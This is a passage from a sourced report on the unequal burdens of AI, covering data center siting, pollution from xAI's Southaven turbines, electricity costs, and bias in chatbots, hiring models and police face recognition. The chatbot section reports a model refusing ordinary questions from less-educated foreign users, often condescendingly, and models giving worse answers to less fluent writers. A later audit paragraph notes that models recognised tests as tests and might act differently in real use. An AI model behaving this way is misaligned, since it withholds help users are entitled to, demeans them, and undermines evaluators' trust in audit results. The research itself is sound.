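Counting by distance gives a similar answer for older sites. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) covers 550 data centers that environmental agencies regulate. About 4 million people live within a mile of one. These neighborhoods had larger shares of people of color than the national median, but usually not larger shares of low-income people. The sample is not random. It includes just under 10% of US data centers and leaves out any facility that had no EPA record under the industry code the researchers searched.

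In Washington State, the advocacy group Front and Centered compiled its own list of data centers because there is no official one. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* reports that over half of the 81 data centers listed were in tracts with the highest shares of people of color. Nearly half were in tracts scoring 7 or above on the state's map of environmental health risks. Data centers are only somewhat overrepresented in those tracts, because the map ranks tracts from 1 to 10 in equal tenths and about 40% of all tracts score 7 or above.

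Washington is also an exception to the national pattern of hyperscale data centers being in mostly white rural areas. Many of its facilities are in the state's dry central and eastern regions, where cheap hydropower attracts them. In Grant County, which is 45% Hispanic, data centers use 37% of the energy.

### What attracts data centers

The Nature Cities study by Ancona and colleagues compared 910 urban areas and found that the number of data centers was most strongly associated with the capacity of local power plants, followed by the number of information technology workers and the quality of internet connections. Cities with more retired coal plants also had more data centers. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* explains that a closed plant leaves behind power lines and grid connections that a data center can use.

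The researchers then added poverty and land prices to an analysis of 2,137 counties. Counties with more poverty had slightly fewer data centers, and land prices made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against the cheap-land explanation, because county averages can hide local differences and the price estimates came from a model calibrated on 2010 data. The analysis did not include race.

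*Study Reveals What Makes Your Community a Magnet for Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a study of 212 facilities run by 11 large technology companies. Researchers compared each facility's tract with four similar tracts that had no data center, which comes closer to the choice a developer makes. The biggest difference was that host tracts had a greater mixture of land uses. They also had more electrical substations, major roads and technology workers. The odds of having a data center were nearly three times as high in tracts with extensive fiber networks.

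None of this rules out discrimination, because past discrimination may have shaped where infrastructure was built. The Kapor Foundation, which advocates racial equity in technology, accuses companies of choosing vulnerable communities as "sacrifice zones", according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide*. Thakur told Gault he doubted that developers were deliberately seeking out communities of color, and attributed the pattern to race being linked to the other factors. That is the "side-effect" discrimination that Mohai and Saha described for hazardous waste, and it fits the evidence on power lines and fiber better than deliberate targeting does.

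### How much location matters for total pollution

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also asked whether pollution from data centers is growing because companies are building more of them or because the industry is moving to places with dirtier electricity. They multiplied each facility's electricity use by the pollution that one extra megawatt-hour causes in its part of the country, based on 13 grid regions and 2023 conditions. They then split the change in pollution between 2024 and 2030 into a scale effect and a composition effect. The scale effect is the growth that would occur if total electricity use rose but each location's share of it stayed the same. The composition effect is the change caused by shifts in those shares.

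Suppose data centers use 100 megawatt-hours of electricity, half from a clean grid where each megawatt-hour does $5 of damage and half from a dirty grid where each does $15. The total damage is $1,000. Later they use 300 megawatt-hours, 45% from the clean grid and 55% from the dirty one, and the damage is $3,150. Higher electricity use accounts for $2,050 of the $2,150 increase, and the shift toward the dirty grid accounts for the other $100, or about 5%.

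In the actual projections, scale accounts for about 97% of the growth in carbon emissions and 97.5% of the growth in damage from local air pollution. If companies built everything they had announced, carbon emissions from data centers would be 61 times as high in 2030 as in 2024. The researchers treat this as an upper limit. It would require 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while the consulting firm McKinsey forecasts 606. The 97% figure doesn't depend much on how many data centers get built, as long as those built are in similar places to those that aren't.

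The 97% figure does not support their inference that steering data centers toward cleaner places would do little to reduce the total. Their calculation measures the effect of moves companies are already planning, which happen to change grid pollution only slightly. It does not measure what a deliberate policy could achieve. In the example, putting all 200 additional megawatt-hours on the clean grid would have cut the increase from $2,150 to $1,000. The researchers estimate that the local air damage from an extra megawatt-hour ranges from about $4 in the best region to $17 in the worst. The power supply in the cleaner regions would limit how far such a policy could go.

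The location of data centers would affect who lives beside them even if it made no difference to the national total. Limiting growth and making siting fairer are therefore separate goals, and a policy could achieve one without helping the other.

### Hosting is not the same as exposure

A data center's presence in a tract does not show how much pollution or noise residents are exposed to, partly because a tract with one small colocation facility counts the same as a tract with a dozen hyperscale ones. Tracts with many large data centers may become common. At the planned rate of 65 openings a month from 2026 to 2030, about 3,900 data centers would go into only roughly 700 tracts.

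Tracts also vary in size, which complicated research on hazardous waste. At the average density of the planned host tracts, 4,000 people would occupy about four square miles, and many rural tracts are much larger. Some residents of a tract will hear the cooling fans at home, while others will never notice the building. A typical planned data center will be about five times as large as one from 2010 to 2023, in an area with about a quarter of the population density. If local nuisances grow in proportion to size, fewer people will live with them, but each person could be more severely affected.

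Data centers' diesel backup generators pollute the air nearby, as do the gas turbines that serve some of them, such as xAI's facilities in Memphis and nearby Southaven. But much of the pollution comes from power plants that may be far away. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate the dollar value of the damage from local air pollution but say their estimates do not indicate which communities suffer it.

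Hampton and Nost also looked at air quality. Neighborhoods within a mile of the 550 facilities they studied had more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than the national median, and people of color in those neighborhoods breathed dirtier air than white residents did. But the measurements include pollution from traffic, factories and everything else nearby, and most of these neighborhoods are urban. They show that data centers are often in places with dirty air, but not whether the air was dirty before the data centers arrived or how much pollution they added. The finding still matters for permits because a new generator is a greater concern where people already breathe dirty air.

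There is less evidence on noise. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of the evidence, found no peer-reviewed study linking health to measured community exposure to data center noise. No one has mapped the noise well enough to tell which groups hear the most of it.

Census figures can also be out of date by the time construction starts. In Augusta, Georgia, officials first authorized a $2 billion data center in 2022 without a public hearing. ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) describes a new housing development ten minutes' walk away. Since Zakiya Mabery bought her home there, two-thirds of the people who have moved in have been Black, and a study using 2020 census figures would not count them as residents of the neighborhood.

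Data centers can also benefit their host communities, which makes their effects harder to judge than those of landfills. In rural Louisiana, where Meta is building a $50 billion data center, community leaders expect 1,000 permanent jobs, and increased sales tax revenue has already paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers. If hyperscale facilities mostly go to white rural areas while smaller ones without such promises remain in more diverse cities, there could be as much racial disparity in the benefits as in the burdens. To test that, researchers would need to compare the benefits each host community receives with the pollution, noise and costs its residents bear.

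## Where do the pollution and the bills from AI's electricity fall?

Most of the air pollution from powering US data centers comes from power plants, and the wind can carry it hundreds of miles. Some companies that can't wait for a grid connection now burn gas on site, which adds pollution nearby. If new power lines and plants push up electricity rates, all of the utility's customers pay more. So a data center's neighbors, the people whose health suffers from its electricity use, and the people who help pay for its power supply are often different people.

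### National estimates

Researchers use models to estimate how many deaths a data center's electricity causes, because they can't trace individual deaths to it. In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) used COBRA, an EPA screening tool. They first worked out what share of the electricity in each of 14 grid regions went to data centers, and attributed the same share of the region's power plant emissions to the data centers. They added emissions from diesel backup generators, assuming that the generators release 10% of what their permits allow. COBRA then estimates where the wind carries the pollution and how much it raises fine particle and ozone levels in each county. It uses earlier health studies to convert those increases into deaths, heart attacks and asthma symptoms, and puts a dollar value on each.

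| Year and scenario | Electricity used by data centers | Deaths | Health cost | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 terawatt-hours | 433 | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 terawatt-hours | 705 | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 terawatt-hours | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | $142 |

Power plants account for more than 90% of the cost in every row, and backup generators for the rest. The figures are rough. Estimates of deaths in 2023 range from 320 to 546, and the forecasts of power plant emissions account only for regulations that existed in May 2018. Han and colleagues call the national effect modest. In 2023 it was 1.3% of the health damage from all the fuel that power plants, factories and buildings burned, and it would reach 3.5% in the high-growth scenario.

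In the worst-affected county, the damage cost roughly $330 per household in 2023, about seven times the national average and about 200 times the cost in the least affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centers in neighboring Virginia.

This map partly reflects the method, which attributes the same percentage of every plant's emissions in a region to data centers. The counties most harmed by data centers are therefore bound to be largely the ones most harmed by power plants in general. The results are good evidence of who lives downwind of the grid's power plants, but they can't show whether data centers cause coal plants in particular to run more. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues tried to estimate something closer to that by using the pollution from one extra megawatt-hour. A county average also hides differences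 between neighborhoods, so it reveals little about how the harm varies by race or income.

Even the exhaust from data centers' backup generators crosses state lines. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and health damage from Virginia's backup generators costs each household in the county an estimated $30 a year. Across the Potomac in Montgomery County, Maryland, the figure is $47. In a long power failure, the generators could use up their annual emissions limits within days. Han and colleagues estimate that if this happened, the damage for the year would be $2.2 to $3 billion, ten times their usual estimate.

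Operators pay for none of this health damage. By the same estimates, it equaled about 44% of the $15.1 billion that data centers spent on electricity in 2023.

Operators could reduce the damage by moving some of their computing between data centers. Han and colleagues simulated this for one technology company's 13 US data centers, letting each use up to 1.5 times its normal amount of electricity. Choosing locations by both electricity price and health damage cut the estimated health cost from $393 million to $292 million and electricity costs by 3%, with almost no change in carbon emissions. Minimizing carbon emissions alone made the health damage slightly worse. The two goals can conflict because the harm from soot, unlike the climate harm from carbon dioxide, depends on who lives downwind.

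The simulation minimizes total damage, though, and one way to do that is to send pollution where fewer people live. The calculation doesn't account for whether those people already breathe dirty air or get anything in return.

### Turbines beside the state line

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, has a data center called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It powers the building with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. As Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would not need air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

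The first turbines arrived that August. Total turbine capacity was about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026, comparable to the country's largest nuclear generating unit, and 1.8 gigawatts by July.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure the effect on nitrogen dioxide, the gas Clark and colleagues had used to compare exposure by race. For each hour, they subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away from the amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines. They then compared this difference in April to July 2026 with the difference at the same hours and dates in the previous two years. It had grown by about 49% of the earlier average level near the turbines. In August and September the increase was more than twice as large.

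They also checked 655 other urban locations across the country. None had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is strong. The increase followed their arrival, grew as the company added more, extended downwind and was greatest when the wind was too weak to disperse the gas. Two other power plants stand within 14 kilometers, but they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same effect. Construction at the site started before the turbines arrived, but there was no detectable increase during that time.

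However, satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air below them. They do not measure the concentration at ground level or show whether it exceeded a federal limit.

### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues define the hotspot as the area where the increase passed a fixed threshold. About 116,000 people live there, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 30,000 of the residents are children. Black residents make up 76% of the hotspot's population, compared with 52% in the surrounding Tennessee county and 33% in the Mississippi one. The hotspot's poverty rate is 27%, compared with 18% in the Tennessee county and 10% in the Mississippi one.

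On the Tennessee side, 93% of the hotspot's residents are Black. Based on the overall figures, the share on the Mississippi side is about 44%. A study that counted only residents of the turbines' census tract, or only residents of the state that approved the turbines, would therefore miss most of the racial disparity. Mohai and Saha found a similar problem with hazardous waste sites near tract boundaries.

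The people exposed to most of the extra gas could not vote in the state that let xAI run the turbines without permits. The disparity in exposure doesn't show that the company chose the site because of race.

The official monitoring network missed the hotspot. The two nearest recently active nitrogen dioxide monitors were 25 and 28 kilometers away, and the closer one had reported no data for 2026 by the end of May. The only monitor in Mississippi with data for the year was about 530 kilometers away. The state also left the turbines out of a draft plan for keeping the county's ozone within federal limits, although the plan projects emissions through 2036.

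### Why the nearest people and the people who die are partly different

The turbines release nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that includes nitrogen dioxide. People near the source breathe the gas directly. The increase that the satellites measured fell by half within about 4 kilometers. But over several hours, some of the nitrogen oxides turn into fine nitrate particles, which the wind carries much farther.

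Qiang and colleagues estimated only the deaths caused by the particles. They calculated how much each type of turbine emits and used an air quality model to track where the pollution goes. They arrived at about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. Of these deaths, 18% are in Mississippi, 35% in Tennessee and 47% in other states. Half occur more than about 150 kilometers from the turbines.

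Pollution can cause more deaths far away than nearby, even though each distant person faces a much smaller added risk. If it raises the yearly risk of death by one in ten million for 20 million distant people, the expected toll is two deaths a year. If it raises the risk by ten times as much for the 116,000 people in the hotspot, the expected toll there is about 0.1 deaths a year.

The estimate leaves out harm from ozone, from particles the turbines emit directly, and from nitrogen dioxide itself, including childhood asthma. Some of this harm falls on the neighbors, so their small share of the deaths understates their share of the burden. The estimate also doesn't give the race of the people who die, so we can't assume that 76% of them are Black.

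A second model estimated 6.0 deaths in total, and using a more recent study of how particles affect health raised the original estimate to 8.5. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' nitrogen oxides did 3.6 times as much health damage as the regional grid's, but in the main model all the turbines' air pollution combined did about as much damage as the grid's, because the grid still burns coal. Moving Colossus 2 to grid power would have spared the neighborhoods near the turbines but done little to reduce the total health damage.

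### Why most of the turbines have no filters

Operators can remove most of the nitrogen oxides with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn them into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the turbines had this equipment, so it evidently works on trailer-mounted turbines. From April to July 2026, the turbines without it produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting it to every turbine would prevent 88% of the deaths.

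Whether a filter is worth its cost depends on how long the regulator expects the turbine to run. A filter on a new turbine prevents about 18 cents of damage for each dollar it costs in one year, and about 33 cents over two years. It takes 9 or 10 years to prevent as much damage as it costs. Over 30 years, each dollar prevents $1.49 to $1.62 of damage, or $1.20 to $1.47 after subtracting the harm from the ammonia that a filter may release. But if Mississippi counted only the damage to its own residents, each dollar would prevent less than 30 cents of damage, even over 30 years.

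A turbine's working life is the right period for judging whether a filter costs too much, because the turbine can move to another site and keep polluting there. The company that leases these turbines to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. South Australia bought nine similar machines for an emergency plant in 2017, and private operators later moved them to two other power stations under 25-year leases. If each regulator considers only a turbine's short stay at one site, each can conclude that a filter costs too much, and the turbine may never get one.

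Mississippi's deadlines make this worse. A July 2026 order let most of the filtered turbines stay through the end of the year, partly because they could meet the limits for a permanent power plant. In September the state moved the deadlines for most of the unfiltered ones to dates between March and July 2027. Under this schedule, every turbine still authorized in January will be unfiltered, and the average emission rate will be about 16% higher than in December.

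Qiang and colleagues recommend emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it is used. They calculate that, in the meantime, running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20% to 34% of the deaths without new equipment.

### The lawsuit over the turbines

In April 2026 the NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for running the turbines without permits. Its lawyers at the environmental law group Earthjustice write in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for an order stopping the turbines while the case continues. The NAACP argued that machines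 more than 100 feet long and weighing 200,000 pounds are not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

The original complaint concerned 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By October there were 69, which could emit more than 5,000 tons according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Those figures are for what the plant could emit, whereas Qiang and colleagues' estimate of about 1,900 metric tons allows for how much the turbines ran.

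Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes xAI's case to a federal appeals court. The company says it had written approval from the state. It also says the government has classified the area as meeting federal air standards, and that monitoring data and expert modeling show no violation. According to xAI, the turbines are temporary, and it has already removed nearly a dozen and is building a permanent plant with permits. It says a shutdown would cost it billions of dollars, disable Grok and disrupt other AI companies' models that run at the site.

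The federal classification is weak evidence about the neighborhoods in the hotspot because they have no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The satellite study did not test whether the air stays within the limits, so the company's modeling could still be right that it does. But the EPA treats fine particles as having no safe level, so xAI could comply with every limit and still cause the estimated deaths.

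The state's approval seems a better argument against heavy fines than against requiring pollution controls. The warning about a sudden shutdown is somewhat persuasive, but it does not show that xAI could not fit more filters.

The federal government sided with xAI. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then end it. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Lin (2026) in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. A Defense Department official told the court that the US military had used Grok in attacks on Iran. The Justice Department also argued that it could dismiss the suit because a federal agency, the EPA, enforces the Clean Air Act.

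On October 19 Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. She wrote that Congress intended to let people sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law. The right to sue is especially important for the hotspot's Tennessee residents, who have little political influence over Mississippi's regulator.

Brown then rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case on October 30. She held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the court did not have to follow the state regulator's view. She also rejected the argument that such lawsuits by private citizens are unconstitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the decision lets the case go forward without settling whether xAI broke the law. The decision also did not order the company to turn anything off.

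Hundreds of people attended a hearing in Southaven in February 2026 to oppose a permit for the permanent plant's 41 turbines, and state regulators approved it unanimously three weeks later, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues*. The permit requires filters and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. But when people raised concerns about the temporary turbines already running, the state excluded those turbines from the review on the ground that they needed no construction permit, so the hearing gave residents no say over them.

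### Noise

Southaven residents also complain about a high-pitched whine and a low rumble. In June 2026 a group of them filed a proposed class action claiming that the plant lowers their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. They allege noise of more than 70 decibels at the edge of residential properties. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

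The mayor's own readings ranged from 39 to 70 decibels. The mayor later said that xAI had complied with the city's requests to reduce the noise, but residents dispute this. The instruments and locations differed too much for these readings to settle the matter. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* also explains that most local limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, while the complaints that specify a pitch mostly describe a steady hum at about 70 to 140 hertz. Low sounds also travel farther and pass through walls more easily, so a facility can meet the limit and still keep people awake. Near an Amazon data center in Virginia, new fans reduced the noise by about 10 decibels at an estimated cost of $30 million, but some of the hum remained. Studies of low-pitched noise from other sources consistently link it to annoyance and link it less firmly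 to poor sleep.

### Who pays for new power lines and plants

In most of the United States, a regulator decides how much a utility can charge and how to divide its costs among households, businesses and large industrial customers. A new data center can lower everyone else's rates by spreading the cost of the existing grid over more sales. It can also raise them if it needs new lines and power plants, which add to the total cost.

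Take a utility that spends $1 billion a year on its grid and power plants and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each costs 10 cents. A data center arrives and buys another 2.5 billion. The effect on other customers depends on what the utility has to build and who pays for it:

| What happens | Cost per kilowatt-hour for other customers |
|---|---|
| The existing grid has enough room | 8 cents |
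| The utility spends another $400 million a year and everyone shares it | 11.2 cents |
| The data center pays the whole $400 million itself, plus its share of the existing costs | 8 cents |
| The utility builds everything and the data center then closes | 14 cents |

The first case is becoming less likely in many places. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Han and colleagues use forecasts of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. Many regional grids can't supply that much more without major upgrades. The last case is a particular risk with AI, because a power line lasts for decades and a company's plans can change within a year. Regulators can protect other customers by making the data center pay for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it.

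The same rise in electricity rates takes a larger share of a poorer household's income. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the increase from 10 to 11.2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $120 to the annual bill. That is 0.6% of a $20,000 income and 0.12% of a $100,000 income. Poorer households usually use somewhat less electricity, which narrows this difference but doesn't eliminate it. They are also more likely to rent, and tenants generally can't replace an old furnace or install solar panels to lower their bills.

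On-site power can keep these costs off other people's bills. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that xAI's investment would keep other customers' rates from rising, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. This is plausible if xAI pays for its own turbines and permanent plant, although its demand for gas could still raise fuel prices. But the arrangement moves part of the burden from the utility's customers to people who live near the turbines, such as a family in South Memphis that could avoid a higher bill but breathe more nitrogen dioxide. Filters would reduce that pollution at xAI's expense rather than other customers'.

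### Who gets the taxes and jobs

Defending the project, Reeves also wrote that xAI was investing $20 billion in Mississippi data centers and would create thousands of jobs. Those figures are of little use for comparing the gains with the harm. Building a data center takes many more workers than running one, so a job count that combines the two can make temporary jobs look permanent. Any tax breaks also reduce what the public receives.

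Taxes follow political boundaries more closely than pollution does. Mississippi and its local governments can tax the Southaven power plant, but most of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee. The Tennessee side can still get some benefit, because Memphis can tax the data center and its residents can commute to jobs in either state. Nearly half of the estimated deaths occur in other states, where people get none of the tax revenue and, in most cases, have no chance at the jobs.

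Meta's data center in a rural Louisiana parish has already paid for teachers' bonuses, which shows that host communities can gain a good deal. Sharing such gains with people downwind is harder, because a community benefits agreement covers the neighbors who negotiate it, and someone 150 kilometers away has no reason to know about the negotiations. Cleaner power plants and filters would help those people more than a share of the revenue.

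## Do the errors of AI systems, and the work behind them, harm some groups more?

Some AI systems make more mistakes about people who are already worse off, but others don't. Chatbots tend to give worse answers to people who write less fluent English, and language models produce harsher judgments of people who speak African American English. In a test of the software British police use to search for faces, wrong matches were far more common for Black women than for white people. In recent hiring tests, however, most models treated Black and white names alike or slightly favored Black names. Nearly all of these studies measure only how often a system is wrong, which is one part of the harm.

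### From an error rate to a burden

How much an AI system's errors harm a group depends on how often the group's members are subject to the system, how often it is wrong about them, how much damage each error does, and what share of the errors is never corrected. Multiplying these four gives a rough estimate of the total harm.

Suppose a city uses a program to check benefit claims for fraud, and two groups of residents have 10,000 members each.

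| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members the program checks in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Share of those checks that wrongly find fraud | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from each error | $500 | $1,000 |
| Share of errors never put right | 20% | 60% |
| Lasting loss to the whole group | $1,000 | $48,000 |

The program is equally accurate for both groups, but Group B loses 48 times as much. More of its members claim benefits, so the program checks eight times as many of them. They have no savings, so a missed payment also leads to late fees on their rent. Fewer of them have the time or help to appeal. Halving the error rate for Group B alone would still leave its loss 24 times as large as Group A's. If its members got errors reversed on appeal as often as Group A's do, the ratio would fall to 16.

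This calculation counts a corrected error as harmless, which is often wrong. Someone who spent a night in jail because of an error has still been harmed, even if a court later clears them. In such cases, the last factor should be the share of the damage that remains after the correction.

### Chatbots and their users

A chatbot can give some users worse answers than others to the same question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and compared the results with those from asking the question alone. On the misconception questions, all three models did worse when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker, and the drop was largest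 when both were true. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops for less educated users were small enough to be due to chance.

One of the models, Claude Opus, refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, it denied the user recognition as well as an answer, saying that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

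Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that their biographies were caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, ran a more realistic test using writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. They had a model translate the requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They scored several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect went with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Answers were about 0.21 points better when the model was ten times as large, and about twice that much better when the most important aspect of fluency went from 1 to 4.

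The models gave less well-organized answers to less well-organized requests, though they did not copy users' spelling mistakes. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write a job application in a second language would therefore get less help than a fluent writer. Part of the gap may have little to do with language, because one of the aspects graded was how fully the writer developed the idea, and a vague request from anyone gets a worse answer. Another model did the grading, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's.

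Voice models can also make more errors for speakers with some accents. According to *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly when the speaker had a General American accent and 88.1% when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. The error rate was therefore nearly twice as high for the Mandarin accent (11.9% versus 6.2%). A Google voice model showed a similar difference.

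These gaps can close. *KatotohananQA* (2025) found that models' truthfulness scores averaged 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino, but GPT-5 did equally well in both. Filipino speakers benefit only if they have access to the better model. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training has also tended to work less reliably in languages that are scarce in the training data. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused career advice to users of any identity tested, although the tone and framing varied.

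People who get worse answers than others may still benefit from a chatbot. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) describes interviews with fewer than eight migrant care workers. Four of them said they could type short, broken English and still get relevant, supportive replies. The sample is tiny, but for people with nobody else to ask, the right comparison may be with no help. A group could bear more errors than others and still be better off than before, but the burden formula leaves out such gains.

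### Judging people by their names and dialect

Researchers can test whether a language model discriminates in hiring by giving it two identical résumés under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose résumés with white-sounding names for a phone screening 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. An earlier experiment had found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large American employers. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favor of Black-sounding names.

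Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as any group difference did. The models nearly always recognized the simplest tests as tests, so they might have behaved differently in real use. Disguised versions showed no gap either, but the disguised rankings for lending and triage were not sensitive enough to rule out a small penalty.

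The evidence is thinner outside the United States. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

Models may treat people differently because of how they write, even if they ignore names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models statements in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race. Many were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". In invented trials where the statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder,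 they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. The researchers argue that developers had filtered out open racism and trained against it, but had done nothing about dialect. The newer résumé results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since auditors usually test names.

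Later work suggests the dialect problem persists. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Dialect bias was mostly small to moderate when a model rated each tweet alone and larger when the model compared two versions of a tweet side by side, as a program that ranks candidates might. Retraining one model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits and increased it for others.

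*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found that ten open-weight models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities in tenants, neighbors and roommates. The models favored Nigerian Standard English over standard American English for tenants, but not for roommates, so prestige seems to matter as well as race. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that most of six models continued African American English text in standard English, but one usually continued it in the dialect.

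These experiments measure associations and hypothetical verdicts rather than real decisions, and several use old or small models. The harm also depends on how often a system processes someone's dialect. Formal job applications rarely contain much dialect, but messages to a landlord, social media posts and police interviews may.

### Face recognition and policing

British police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photos. The software lists similar faces, which officers review. Police can set a minimum similarity score for the list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photos of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any face listed was wrong.

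At one threshold, the software listed a wrong face in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At a stricter threshold, the software listed no wrong faces, but it found people who were in the database only 91.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% without a threshold.

A wrong match harms somebody in the database who looks like the person in the photo, so the burden also depends on whom the police search for and whose photos they hold. The test database had equal numbers of white, Black and Asian faces, but the real one consists of people whom police have taken into custody. A group that police arrest more often is therefore more exposed to wrong matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

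Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passersby with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, London's police arrested 962 people after using it, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. They also recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, none of which led to an arrest.

The eight-in-ten figure could reflect less accurate matching, more scanning of Black people, or both. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party politician who wants the police to stop using the cameras, says over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations (*New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, London Assembly press release, 2026). That alone is weak evidence of more scanning, since many areas are above average, but some of the sites were 34% to 40% Black.

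In a trial in Essex, 188 actors walked past facial recognition cameras, which let researchers control for how often each group was scanned. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If the software were equally accurate for everyone, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The software also correctly identified Black people on the watchlist more often than others, so a white person wanted by the police was more likely to get past the cameras undetected. Essex police paused their use of the cameras, revised their procedures and then said they were ready to resume.

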